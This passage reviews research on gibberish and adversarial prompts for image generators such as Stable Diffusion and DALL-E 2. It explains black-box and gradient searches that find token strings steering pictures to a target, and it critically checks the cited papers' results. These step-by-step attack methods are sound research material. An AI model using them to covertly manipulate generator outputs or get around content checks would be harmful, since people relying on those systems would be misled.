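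These words averaged 0.371 on a measure of how consistent each word's pictures were, where 1 is perfect, while random controls averaged 0.209. Three words, "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix", scored 1. But "crashax" contains "crash" and "broomix" contains "broom", so fragments of real words explain those two scores at least as well as sound does. The measure also doesn't test whether the pictures suit the sound of the word, so a string that always produced the same chair would score 1.

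### Pictures from between two words

An invented word may also resemble two real words at once. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, studied what Stable Diffusion draws from an embedding that lies between two nouns. They took 1,000 random pairs from a list of common, easily pictured nouns and mixed the embeddings of each pair:

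e = r · e_A + (1 − r) · e_B

Setting r = 0.5 gives the midpoint between two nouns. Ten pictures were generated from each mixture, and a CLIP score was used to decide which nouns each picture showed. At the midpoint, 62% of the pairs gave blended images, meaning that at least two of the ten pictures showed both nouns. In 86% of the pairs, each noun appeared in at least two pictures, though not necessarily the same ones. Some pictures placed one thing inside the other, such as a calf in a cave. Others merged the two, such as an armoured spider from "armour" and "spider".

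The 62% is the share of pairs, not pictures, that produced blends. If every successful pair had only the required two blended pictures, about 12% of all the pictures would be blends. CLIP's judgments also add some uncertainty. It reported blends for 14% to 26% of the pairs even when one noun made up 90% of the mixture, and Matsuhira and colleagues warn that it makes mistakes with abstract pictures.

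They wanted to use blending to illustrate invented words. CLIP's own encoder isn't designed to place such words near others that sound alike, so they trained a separate one for this purpose. Their system works in four steps:

1. The new encoder takes the pronunciation of the invented word and gives it an embedding near those of similar-sounding words.
2. The program finds the known words with the closest embeddings and calculates how to combine them to approximate the invented word's embedding.
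3. It combines the same words' per-token vectors in the same proportions, because Stable Diffusion needs a vector for each token.
4. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the result.

The system places "broin" near "brain" and "bone", "blour" near "flower" and "flour", and "calve" (a real English verb) near "calf" and "cave". For 242 invented words, the software found blends of the two nearest nouns in 55% to 71% of cases, depending on how the program did the conversion.

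This is only an analogy for what happens when someone types a string into the ordinary Stable Diffusion. Matsuhira and colleagues chose the two nouns and put the embedding exactly between them, or trained an encoder to put it near similar-sounding words. They also left out invented words that weren't roughly midway between their two nearest neighbours. CLIP's encoder has never received pronunciations, and the vector it gives a gibberish string may not lie between any two words.

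The experiment shows that Stable Diffusion can draw recognizable things from an embedding that belongs to neither word. This makes it more plausible that a gibberish string like the one for bugs, which gave mixed results, could do the same. The idea fits "Apoploe vesrreaitais" less well because that string consistently gave birds. With an open model, someone could test the idea by computing a gibberish string's embedding, finding the closest mixture of two nouns, and comparing the pictures each produces.

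## Finding gibberish prompts by trial and scoring

A program can find a working gibberish prompt by trying a string, scoring the resulting pictures, and using the score to choose the next string. It doesn't need a list of Latin names or foreign words. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompting for Black Box Foundation Models*, found "turbo lhaff✓" this way. When they put it in front of "a picture of a mountain", Stable Diffusion drew dogs.

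The program only has to submit text and evaluate the returned images, which is also all Daras and Dimakis could do with DALL-E 2. Maus and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 because thousands of trials on DALL-E 2 could have been too expensive. Anyone with access to a model's weights can instead compute gradients, which show directly how to change the input.

### The score

The score comes from ResNet18, a ready-made image classifier. It gives every picture a probability for each of 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If g(R) is the probability that picture R belongs to the target class, the loss of that picture is

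ℓ(R) = −log g(R)

The loss is 0 when the classifier is certain of the target, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. Because pictures vary with the seed, the program looks for the prompt p with the lowest expected loss, which it estimates from five pictures:

minimize over allowed p: E[ℓ(R)] ≈ (1/5) · [ℓ(R₁) + … + ℓ(R₅)]

The logarithm heavily penalises a single bad picture. Suppose one string produces four pictures with a dog probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 0.01. Its average loss is 1.01. A second string that produces five pictures at 0.4 each ranks higher because its average loss is only 0.92. The search therefore favours strings that work across seeds, the kind of consistency that made "Apoploe vesrreaitais" interesting.

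### From numbers back to tokens

Tokens are hard to search because a program can't change a token slightly. Maus and colleagues therefore search over the vectors that CLIP's text encoder looks up for its tokens. Each vector has 768 numbers, so four tokens give 3,072 numbers, and the program can change any of them slightly.

A changed vector usually no longer belongs to any token, and nobody can type it into a prompt. The program replaces it with the nearest token it may use, a step that Maus and colleagues call token space projection:

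proj(e) = the allowed token t with the smallest ‖v(t) − e‖

Here e is the proposed vector and v(t) is the vector of token t. In an invented example with two numbers per token, "dog" is at (0, 1), "turbo" at (1, 1) and "oil" at (−1, 0). The proposal (0.3, 0.9) lies 0.32 from "dog", 0.71 from "turbo" and 1.58 from "oil", so it becomes "dog". If the rules forbid "dog", it becomes "turbo".

The whole search repeats four steps:

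1. An optimizer proposes a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. The program projects each quarter of the list to the nearest allowed token and joins the four tokens into a string.
3. Stable Diffusion generates five pictures from the string, and ResNet18 scores them.
4. The optimizer uses the average loss to make its next proposal.

Maus and colleagues call this a black-box method because it doesn't use the internals of the image generator. But its token vectors come from the same CLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion uses. Tokens with related uses often have similar vectors, so the tokens near a promising one tend to be worth trying too.

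### One round of Square Attack

Maus and colleagues compared two optimizers. The simpler one adapts *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), a method for fooling image classifiers. Square Attack changes the colour of a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change only if the loss falls. A list of token vectors has no squares, so the version for prompts changes a random subset of the numbers in the vectors instead.

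In one round, the program picks about a tenth of the 3,072 numbers. It makes several copies of the current list and replaces those numbers in each copy with random values near the old ones. It then projects every copy to tokens and scores the resulting pictures. If the best copy has a lower loss than the current list, it becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the program keeps the old list and picks another tenth.

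Suppose the current string has a loss of 4.2, which corresponds to a dog probability of about 1.5%. One copy may project to the same four tokens, because the changes were too small to make a different token the nearest. A second copy may differ by one token and have a loss of 4.6, and a third may differ by another token and have a loss of 3.5. The program continues from the third because it has the lowest loss.

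The size of the random changes depends on how much the previous round's scores varied. Maus and colleagues say this helps avoid large steps near the end of a search, but their formula divides by the spread of the scores, so the steps get larger when all the candidates have similar scores.

### One round of Bayesian optimization

Unlike Square Attack, which keeps only the current string, Bayesian optimization keeps all the scores and fits a statistical model to them, usually a Gaussian process. The model gives a predicted loss and an uncertainty for every point in the search space. But with 3,072 dimensions, most of the space is far from any string the program has tried, and an ordinary version would use all its allotted trials exploring it.

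Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, dealt with this by restricting the search to a box around the best point so far, called a trust region. Their method, TuRBO, was still the state of the art for problems with many dimensions according to *Scalable neural network-based blackbox optimization* (2025). Maus and colleagues started it with 100 random points and used its default settings for the box. One round goes as follows:

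1. The program fits the Gaussian process to all the scores it has.
2. It centres the box on the best point. The sides start at 0.8 of the search range and are longer in directions where the loss seems to change slowly.
3. It scatters up to 5,000 candidate points in the box. With Eriksson's settings, each candidate differs from the centre in only about 20 of the 3,072 numbers.
4. It draws a random function from the Gaussian process, which is one possible picture of how the loss varies, and selects the candidate where that function is lowest. This is called Thompson sampling.
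5. It projects the selected point to tokens, generates five pictures and adds the new score to its data.

Drawing a random function balances returning to points that should be good with trying new ones. The function stays close to the model's prediction where its uncertainty is low, but where uncertainty is high it can dip very low by chance, which leads the program to try a new point there.

The program resizes the box according to its progress. In Eriksson's experiments, three successes in a row doubled the box's sides, and a long enough run of failures halved them. If the sides fall below 1/128 of the range, the program discards the box and starts another. Maus and colleagues acknowledge that searching within a box is short-sighted, because a much better string may lie outside it. But the method lets the program use the results of earlier trials, which saves a good deal of computing because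 each trial can require up to five pictures.

### Three tasks and their success rates

Maus and colleagues set the two optimizers three tasks. In the first, the optimizers could use any token, including the name of the target. The targets were 400 ordinary ImageNet classes and 150 broader ones, such as "wolf", which covers timber wolves, white wolves, red wolves and coyotes. In the second, they banned tokens related to the target. In the third, they kept the ban and required the tokens to come before a prompt for something else: "a picture of a dog", "a picture of a mountain" or "a picture of the ocean". "Turbo lhaff✓" is a solution to the third task.

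Each search could try up to 5,000 prompts in the first two tasks and 10,000 in the third, but it stopped early after 1,000 or 3,000 prompts without progress. At five pictures per prompt, the limit was 25,000 or 50,000 pictures per target. Stable Diffusion generated the pictures with a guidance scale of 7.5 and 25 denoising steps.

Maus and colleagues used two measures of success. A string has a "majority" if ResNet18 ranks the target first in at least three of five pictures. It "beats the name" if its loss is lower than both the loss for the target's name alone and the loss for "a picture of a" followed by the name. The second measure makes little sense with a contrary prompt, so they left it out of the third task.

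| Task and targets | TuRBO: majority | TuRBO: beats the name | TuRBO: both | Square Attack: majority | Square Attack: beats the name | Square Attack: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any tokens, ordinary | 18.5% | 36.8% | 10.5% | 1.5% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Any tokens, broad | 42.0% | 61.3% | 36.0% | 12.7% | 23.3% | 7.3% |
| Related tokens banned, ordinary | 58.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 8.3% | 58.3% | 8.3% |
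| Related tokens banned, broad | 60.0% | 75.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Contrary prompt, ordinary | 25.0% | – | – | 0.0% | – | – |
| Contrary prompt, broad | 37.3% | – | – | 0.0% | – | – |

Square Attack can't have met both measures for 10% of the broad targets in the second task if it never got a majority there, so one entry must be wrong.

Banning the most useful tokens made the search harder, although the table seems to show the opposite. Maus and colleagues tried the ban on only 12 ordinary and 20 broad targets, all chosen from those for which a search had already reached a majority. The ban therefore cut the majority rate for the 12 ordinary targets from 100% to 58.3% (7 of 12). If a target that failed with all tokens allowed would also fail with fewer, TuRBO would reach a majority under the ban for only about 11% of ordinary targets in general (0.185 × 0.583) and 25% of broad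 ones.

Maus and colleagues describe TuRBO's success in the first task as consistently high, which overstates a rate of 18.5%. They chose ordinary targets whose names are single tokens, so the program could have used the target's own name. A failure in this task therefore often means that the search missed a string that would have worked.

Beating the name is weaker evidence than it sounds. Under the ban, Square Attack beat the name for 7 of the 12 ordinary targets but got a majority for only one, so the name must have scored badly for at least six. Some names may have been ambiguous ("pickup" and "mask" were both targets), or one odd picture may have lowered the average.

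The third task gives the most impressive result, because four tokens have to outweigh a plain English phrase. TuRBO found tokens that did this for about a third of the combinations of target and phrase. The 37.3% for broad targets matches 22 successes in 59 combinations, which is the total for 20 targets and three phrases if dogs are not paired with "a picture of a dog".

### What the ban on related tokens leaves in

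Maus and colleagues tested each token as a prompt by itself and banned it if the log probability of the target was above −3.0, which is a probability of about 5%. A token that raises the probability of a dog to 4% is therefore allowed, although that is forty times the 0.1% each class would get if probability were split evenly among 1,000 classes. Four such tokens might produce a dog together even if none does so alone, much as several weak fragments could add up in a macaronic string.

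The examples show how much gets through. All the strings in this table met the ban.

| Target | String found | Followed by |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | louisiana argonhilton deta | – |
| Lipstick | eyebrows octavia assumptions, plus a symbol | – |
| Piano | wider organist cart | – |
| Toiletry | artist led whitening oil | – |
| Aircraft | pegasus yorkshire wwii taken | a picture of the ocean |
| Sports car | jaguar fp euphoria idan | a picture of the ocean |
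| Ballplayer | fiji players hormoncaine | a picture of a mountain |
| Person | cllr mods | a picture of a dog |

DebugML's *Adversarial Prompts*, a blog post by the same researchers, calls the tokens in the aircraft string dissimilar to the target. But Pegasus was the name of an aircraft engine, Yorkshire had many bomber airfields in the Second World War, and "wwii taken a picture" reads like part of the caption to an old photograph. "Jaguar" alone may produce the animal, but it is also a make of sports car. "Whitening oil" describes a toiletry fairly well. These strings are odd, but most aren't gibberish in the way that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is.

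The piano string also shows how fragments can get around the ban. The later version of the paper, *Black Box Adversarial Prompting* (2023), splits it into "wider", "organi", "st" and "cart". Neither "organi" nor "st" produced a piano when Maus and colleagues tried it alone, but together they spell "organist", someone who plays a keyboard instrument. A ban on single tokens can't prevent such combinations, and checking all pairs would require about 2.4 billion tests. Maus and colleagues found even the 50,000 single tokens so demanding to check that they limited this part to 32 targets.

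"Turbo lhaff✓" looks more like real gibberish, although it too may contain pieces of dog names. "Lha" begins "Lhasa apso" and "aff" begins "affenpinscher", which are both breeds. Like the comparison between "Apoploe" and the names of bird families, this one is weak because it was made after the result was known. The pieces also don't match the tokens shown in the paper, which are "turbo", "l", "ha", "ff" and apparently the check mark. Those are five tokens, but the search selected four. Stable Diffusion's tokenizer may have divided the finished text differently, in which case the model didn't receive exactly the tokens that the search had selected.

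Maus and colleagues found that none of the prompt's tokens produced a dog image on its own. A combination such as "lhaff" could still be the cause. A swap test like the one for "uccoisegeljaros" could show which tokens matter.

### Satisfying a classifier and drawing the thing

The search rewards a high dog probability from ResNet18, which an image could get without showing a dog. Square Attack was designed to exploit this gap by changing pixels until a classifier gives a wrong answer. A search over prompts has much less room to do that, because it controls only four tokens and Stable Diffusion generates the image. The mountain example does produce recognizable dogs, but the paper shows only a few pictures for a few targets. It also reports no human ratings, so its success rates are based on the classifier's labels.

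An image also counts toward the majority if the target class ranks first, even with a low probability. ResNet18 has no "none of these" class, so some class will rank first even for an abstract pattern. In the third task, an image of a dog standing on a mountain could also count as a success, even though "a picture of a mountain" still had its usual effect.

The classifier's categories can also make a related word look unrelated, as the "person" example illustrates. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include very few kinds of people, mainly ballplayers, bridegrooms and scuba divers. "Cllr" is a British abbreviation for "councillor", but a picture of a councillor would probably get a label such as "suit". Even if the token produced a person every time, it could therefore pass the ban and be recorded in the single-token test as not producing the target.

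The highest of thousands of scores is partly luck. Suppose each picture from a string has an independent 20% chance of showing a dog. The probability that at least three of five pictures show one is then about 0.058, so about six in a hundred such strings would produce a majority of dogs by chance. Generating five new pictures from each winning string, and having a second classifier and judges who don't know the target label them, would show how many of the successes hold up.

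### How many strings could work

The success of these searches may suggest that Stable Diffusion has a large hidden vocabulary, but simple arithmetic suggests a less surprising explanation. Maus and colleagues give the size of CLIP's token list as 49,408. The number of ordered sequences of four tokens is therefore

49,408⁴ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸

If there were a million things to draw, a generous estimate, and every sequence drew one of them, each thing would have six trillion sequences on average. The real distribution is surely very uneven, and many sequences contain the plain name of what they produce. But even if only one sequence in a billion produced dogs, about six billion sequences would. Even a list of 494 nonsense fragments, 1% of the tokens, would allow about 60 billion sequences.

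Since the model draws something for every string, a very large number of odd strings should produce any common subject. "Turbo lhaff✓" is presumably one of them, which doesn't imply that the model learned it as a name during training. Each of these strings may have billions of equivalents, whereas a thing has only a few accepted names in a vocabulary.

The arithmetic doesn't explain why people or programs find such strings so quickly. If one sequence in a billion worked, 5,000 random tries would succeed about once in 200,000 searches. TuRBO did far better, so either working strings are much more common than that, or the program uses partial successes to find them. Trying 5,000 random strings per target would help distinguish these explanations. If that found a working string for half of the targets, and working strings were about equally common for each target, roughly one random string in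 7,000 would work. Maus and colleagues compared their search with random sampling for language-model prompts, but they report no such comparison for pictures.

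## Finding gibberish prompts with gradients

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that CLIP's text encoder gives "Apoploe vesrreaitais" a vector close to the one for "bird", which would make the phrase an adversarial example for the encoder. They suggested finding more such strings by attacking CLIP with methods that use the model's weights.

Anyone with an open CLIP model can test whether "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is unusually close to "bird" by encoding both, along with a few hundred other nouns and some other gibberish, and comparing the distances. Later work concentrated on searching, where a program starts from a target and looks for strings whose vectors lie near it. A successful search shows that such strings exist, but not that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is one of them.

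With access to the weights, the search needs much less computation than the query-only method of Maus and colleagues, which had to generate pictures to score each candidate. The gradient shows how a small change to each number in the prompt's token vectors would affect the loss. One forward and one backward pass through CLIP compute the whole gradient without generating a picture.

### One step of PEZ

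Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced a simple method of this kind, called PEZ. It starts from a target image x and looks for a prompt whose text embedding points in the same direction as the image's embedding:

L(P) = 1 − cos(f(P), h(x))

Here P is the list of token vectors in the prompt, f is CLIP's text encoder and h its image encoder.

Following the gradient soon leads to vectors that belong to no token. PEZ therefore keeps a continuous copy of the prompt, P, and at each step finds the real tokens nearest to it, P′. It computes the gradient at the real tokens but applies it to the continuous copy:

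P′ = Proj(P)

P ← P − γ · ∇L(P′)

The learning rate γ sets the size of the step. After the last step, the program projects P once more and outputs the tokens.

For a small invented example, take a prompt of one token with two numbers in its vector, and assume that the text encoder leaves the vector unchanged. The target image's embedding is (0, 1). The token list has only "stone" at (1, 0) and "feather" at (0.6, 0.8), and the continuous copy starts at (0.9, 0.1). One step with γ = 0.3 goes as follows:

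1. The continuous copy lies 0.14 from "stone" and 0.76 from "feather", so P′ is "stone".
2. The cosine similarity between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0, so the loss is 1.
3. The gradient at "stone" is (0, −1), which means that raising the second number would lower the loss.
4. The program moves the continuous copy to (0.9, 0.1) − 0.3 · (0, −1) = (0.9, 0.4).

The nearest token is still "stone", so the next step uses the same gradient and moves the copy to (0.9, 0.7). Now "feather" is nearest, and the loss falls to 0.2.

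The example also shows why the continuous copy is useful. If the program had replaced the copy with "stone" after every step, it would have moved from (1, 0) to (1, 0.3), gone back to (1, 0), and repeated this forever. Wen and colleagues compared PEZ with two older methods, AutoPrompt and FluentPrompt, which project after every step and can get stuck like this if the learning rate is wrong. Ignoring real tokens until the end doesn't work well either. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *EDITOR* that freely optimized vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.167 with their projections onto the token list.

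### Scores and sample strings

Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on 100 random images from each of four collections: LAION (images from the web), MS COCO (everyday photographs), Celeb-A (portraits of celebrities) and Lexica.art (AI-generated paintings). They ran PEZ for 3,000 steps per image, using an open version of CLIP that has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2. They then generated pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion. To score the pictures, they measured the cosine similarity between each picture's embedding and the original image's, using a larger CLIP model that was not used in the search.

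The main competitor was CLIP Interrogator, which uses a captioning model to describe the image and then adds matching keywords from a bank of more than 100,000 artists' names and stock phrases.

| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| AutoPrompt | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
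| PEZ, using only tokens from the keyword bank | 8 | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.629 | 0.740 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 32 | 0.694 | 0.663 | 0.540 | 0.730 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Continuous vectors, never projected | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

PEZ scores only 0.003 to 0.019 higher than the two older gradient methods. Its strength is that its prompts can be short. With eight tokens, it beat CLIP Interrogator with 32 on every collection except Lexica.art, whose users' favourite phrases are mostly in CLIP Interrogator's keyword bank.

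Restricting PEZ to tokens from the keyword bank raised its score on all four collections. The pictures were closer to the originals even though the restriction removes possible solutions and so can't improve the best achievable CLIP loss. The strangest tokens in PEZ's unrestricted prompts seem to have done more to lower the CLIP loss than to improve the pictures. Similarly, longer prompts kept lowering the loss, but the pictures were best at about 16 tokens.

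The continuous vectors did worst, even though Stable Diffusion has the same text encoder as the CLIP model used to find them. This is probably because the image network learned only from encodings of captions made of real tokens. Continuous vectors can produce an embedding that CLIP rates highly but that the image network can't use well. Projecting the vectors to real tokens limits this mismatch.

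PEZ's prompts mix ordinary words, names, emojis and run-together fragments. One prompt for a picture of a campfire under the night sky contains "milkyway" and "campfire". Another, which captures the style of several pictures, begins "npr anime novels pureibanganesha irvin paints encapsulmondo". Some of the odd compounds form because a token without the tokenizer's end-of-word mark joins onto the next. "Anime", "novels" and "paints" suit an illustration style, but "encapsulmondo" has no obvious connection to it.

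Wen and colleagues also joined the prompts for two unrelated images, one of painted horses on a beach and one of a sunset in a forest, and got pictures that combined both. Daras and Dimakis did not consistently get such combinations with birds and bugs. But Wen and colleagues show only a few examples, and their prompts contain many recognizable words.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the original conjecture because it compares text with text. The program takes a long prompt written by a person and searches for a shorter one with nearly the same text embedding. Prompts of three or four tokens still gave pictures with much the same content. To test the conjecture directly, someone could make "a photo of a bird" the target and ban all tokens that occur in the names of birds.

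### Prompts that CLIP rates too highly

*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the clearest evidence that such searches find adversarial examples. Williams and colleagues generated ten pictures from each of 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. They then used each of seven methods to try to recover a prompt from every picture, and generated two new pictures from each recovered prompt.

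Five of the methods, including PEZ, searched for prompts that maximized CLIP similarity to the picture. On average, the prompts found by each of the five had higher CLIP similarity to the picture than the prompt that had produced it. But the pictures made from these prompts were less similar to the originals than new pictures made from the original prompts. On KID, a measure of the difference between two sets of images (lower is better), the original prompts scored about 0, PEZ's prompts scored 0.048, and captions from BLIP-2, an ordinary captioning model, scored 0.049. On FID, a related measure where lower is also better, the original prompts scored 210, the captions 270, and PEZ's prompts 280.

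So a string's text embedding can be closer to a picture's embedding than an accurate description's is, without the string being a better prompt for that picture. This supports a general form of the conjecture, since CLIP's text encoder does have such adversarial examples, though most of them aren't meaningless. For a picture of a friendly goblin covered in branches and moss, PEZ's string included "loki", "orc", "goofy" and "smiling", along with nonsense such as "arbormates". Another method's string contained "criticalrole", the name of a web series based on Dungeons & Dragons, a game with many such creatures.

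The conjecture is only about where a gibberish string's vector lies, so it is compatible with the idea that fragments of real words explain how it got there. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" may lie close to "bird" because "apo" and "plo" occur in the names of bird families. Measuring the vector could confirm the conjecture without settling whether fragments are the cause.

Gradients may matter less than the quality of these results suggests. One of the five searches, Greedy Coordinate Gradients, uses the gradient to choose promising replacements for single tokens, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. Another picks the replacements at random. The two performed about equally well, and both came close to their best result within 25 steps, or about 12,800 strings at 512 candidates per step. High-scoring odd strings must be fairly easy to reach if random token swaps can find them in so few tries.

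### Vectors that no typed string has

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, gave up the requirement that a prompt consist of real tokens. Their method, textual inversion, takes three to five pictures of one thing, such as a particular teapot, and learns a new vector for a placeholder, S*. The program puts the placeholder into neutral sentences such as "A photo of S*", adds noise to the pictures, and looks for the vector v that lets the diffusion model predict this noise best:

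v* = the v that minimizes E ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c(y))‖²

Here zₜ is the compressed picture with noise added at step t, ε is that noise, ε_θ is the model's prediction of that noise, and c(y) is the encoded sentence, which contains v. This is the same error used to train the model, but now the networks stay fixed and only v changes. Learning one vector took about two hours.

The result works much like a new word. Users can write "an oil painting of S*", and in one example a bowl learned this way could hold food. But v* isn't in the encoder's table of token vectors, so a program has to insert it because users can't type it into an ordinary prompt. Gibberish strings can only combine vectors already in the table.

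Gal and colleagues found a trade-off between likeness and flexibility. Vectors far from those of real words captured more details of the object than vectors close to them, but were much harder to combine with text describing new scenes and styles. The same trade-off appeared when people ranked the pictures. This trade-off may help explain why some gibberish strings work alone but fail when the style changes, if their embeddings also lie far from those of ordinary text. However, gibberish strings are made of ordinary tokens, so the explanation would have to apply to the encoded string as a whole.

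Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, added one vector to the end of the prompt "A photo of a cat" and adjusted it using gradients from image classifiers run on the generated picture. With one such vector, Stable Diffusion drew a car and no cat. Adding the word "car" instead often produced both.

Although the subject of the picture had changed, CLIP's embedding of the altered prompt was still closer to "A photo of a cat" (similarity 0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546). This counts against the idea that a prompt's position in CLIP's embedding space fully determines its picture. Stable Diffusion receives a separate vector for each token, so one unusual vector can affect the image network without moving the embedding of the whole prompt much. DALL-E 2 depends more on that overall embedding, so the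 idea may still be right for "Apoploe vesrreaitais".

Vectors with this effect are rare. Liu and colleagues counted a search as successful if more than 80% of the pictures made with the vector lacked the object in the prompt. By human judgment, 87.5% of the searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded, while randomly chosen vectors never did. A successful search therefore shows that the image network can respond strongly to a vector it never received in training, but it doesn't suggest that arbitrary vectors will have the same effect.

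### Gradients through the diffusion model

PEZ optimizes a prompt to match an image according to CLIP, but the generator may draw something different from that prompt. Computing the gradient from the generated picture would avoid this mismatch, but it requires storing intermediate values from all of the many denoising steps that produce the picture. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*, estimate that this would take about 750 gigabytes of memory for 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.

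Their solution is to compute the gradient through only a few steps. The model first removes noise as usual, without storing anything for the gradient. At a chosen step, the program starts recording and continues for K more steps. It then skips the rest by estimating the finished picture from the current noisy one:

x̂₀ = (xₛ − √(1 − ᾱₛ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₛ

This is the formula for adding noise, solved for the original image. Here s is the step at which recording stops, and ε̂ is the network's prediction of the noise. In an invented one-pixel example where xₛ is 1.0, ᾱₛ is 0.64 and the predicted noise is 0.5, the estimate is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.875. Wang and colleagues set K to 1 in their experiments.

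They also needed a gradient for the choice of words. The program replaces the word at each position in the prompt with a weighted mixture of candidates, such as 70% of one word's vector and 30% of another's, so that the weights can change gradually. Random noise in the weights keeps the program from settling too early. Once the weights have improved, the program draws actual words from them and refines the prompt by recombining and altering the best ones.

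The resulting prompts are readable because the candidates are real words. ChatGPT proposed up to five substitutes for each word in the user's prompt, and Wang and colleagues required the altered prompt to stay close in meaning. Even so, human judges found that 44% of the attacks on Stable Diffusion 1 succeeded, meaning the pictures no longer fitted the original prompt. A successful attack is the reverse of "Apoploe vesrreaitais", since readers can still understand the prompt but the model no longer draws what it describes.

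Liu and colleagues found similar failures by letting a language model propose the next word. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually worked, but when "fighting" replaced "and", 97% of the pictures had no cat. So image models can fail to follow a clear sentence, even though some strings that readers find meaningless affect their pictures reliably.

### Readable prompts compared with gibberish

Optimized prompts turn into gibberish because PEZ's loss doesn't reward readable text and most token sequences are unreadable, not because gibberish works better on the model. Li and colleagues showed this by starting PEZ from a sensible caption instead of random tokens. The prompts became more readable, though still far from normal English, and the similarity of the pictures hardly changed (0.713 instead of 0.714).

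They measured readability by perplexity, which is low if a language model finds the text predictable:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the language model gives token i after the preceding tokens, and N is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/80, the perplexity would be 80. The prompts PEZ found had a perplexity of 2,953 when it started from a caption and 15,663 when it started randomly.

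Li and colleagues' own method, EDITOR, avoids gibberish by optimizing the output of the text encoder instead of its input:

1. A captioning model describes the target image, and Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns the caption into vectors.
2. Gradients through the diffusion model adjust these vectors until the generated picture resembles the target.
3. A separate language model, trained on pairs of texts and their encoded vectors, translates the result back into text. It then revises the text to bring its encoding closer to the optimized vectors.

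After translation, the cosine similarity to the optimized vectors was 0.737, far better than the 0.167 from choosing the nearest tokens.

The EDITOR paper compares its method with others on 100 images from each of four collections, including Flickr photographs and DiffusionDB, a gallery of pictures that users made with Stable Diffusion. One of these other methods, PH2P, projects to real tokens, as PEZ does, but takes its gradients from the diffusion model. Another, VGD, has a language model write the prompt with guidance from CLIP. In a third, PRISM, a model that can process images and text revises the prompt after comparing the resulting picture with the target.

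| Method | MS COCO | LAION | Flickr | DiffusionDB | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.766 | 8,040–10,897 |
| PH2P | 0.789 | 0.826 | 0.755 | 0.742 | 7,287–11,804 |
| VGD | 0.725 | 0.769 | 0.715 | 0.780 | 537–701 |
| PRISM | 0.759 | 0.817 | 0.750 | 0.822 | 173–222 |
| EDITOR | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.776 | 0.807 | 81–187 |

The first four columns of numbers give the CLIP similarity between the new pictures and the target. On each collection, at least one of the readable methods matched or beat both gibberish methods. The lead over PH2P was only 0.007 on MS COCO, and EDITOR only tied with PH2P on LAION. EDITOR also did best on all four collections by LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that doesn't use CLIP. Li and colleagues were testing their own method, and 100 images per collection isn't many, but Williams and colleagues had also found PRISM's readable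 prompts better than PEZ's.

Readability alone isn't enough, since VGD's readable prompts did worse than PEZ's on two collections. Plain captions also gave mixed results. Janus-Pro, the best of the models Li and colleagues tried for captioning, scored 0.742 on the Flickr photographs, between PEZ and PH2P. The best methods for producing readable prompts describe the image and also use the generator to check or adjust the prompt.

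Two papers from 2026 also recover readable prompts from images. *PromptEvolver* has a vision-language model combine and alter whole sentences, using the target image as a guide, and reports better results than recent competing methods. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues that a prompt alone can't reliably reproduce a picture, because the starting noise determines part of it, so its method recovers the noise as well.

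Gibberish no longer has a clear advantage over readable prompts for copying a picture. Some unreadable string may still work better than every sentence, since sentences are a tiny share of all possible strings. But a search guided by CLIP can't reliably identify it, because CLIP also gives high scores to strings that produce worse pictures.

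## Whether gibberish prompts work on other and newer models

Daras and Dimakis reported their strings only for DALL-E 2, and PEZ searches for prompts on a single CLIP model. Typing the same string into a second model can help locate the source of its effect, since two models usually share some components and differ in others. There are four places to look:

- The training captions. If captions link "pajar" with birds, a string containing it should work in any model that learned from similar captions.
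- The token list. If the effect depends on how CLIP's tokenizer happens to split the string, it should disappear in a model with a different list.
- The text encoder. If only one encoder places the string near "bird", the string should work in generators that use this encoder and fail in the others.
- The image generator. If a generator falls back on birds for unfamiliar input, another generator with the same encoder should draw something else.

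### The same strings in DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini

Millière compared DALL-E 2 with DALL-E mini, which isn't a diffusion model, was trained on different data, and uses the tokenizer of BART, a language model. Many of his macaronic strings still worked in both models, but some did not.

| String | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | Butterflies | Butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
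| voiscellpajaraux | Birds | Houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | Lizards | Houses |

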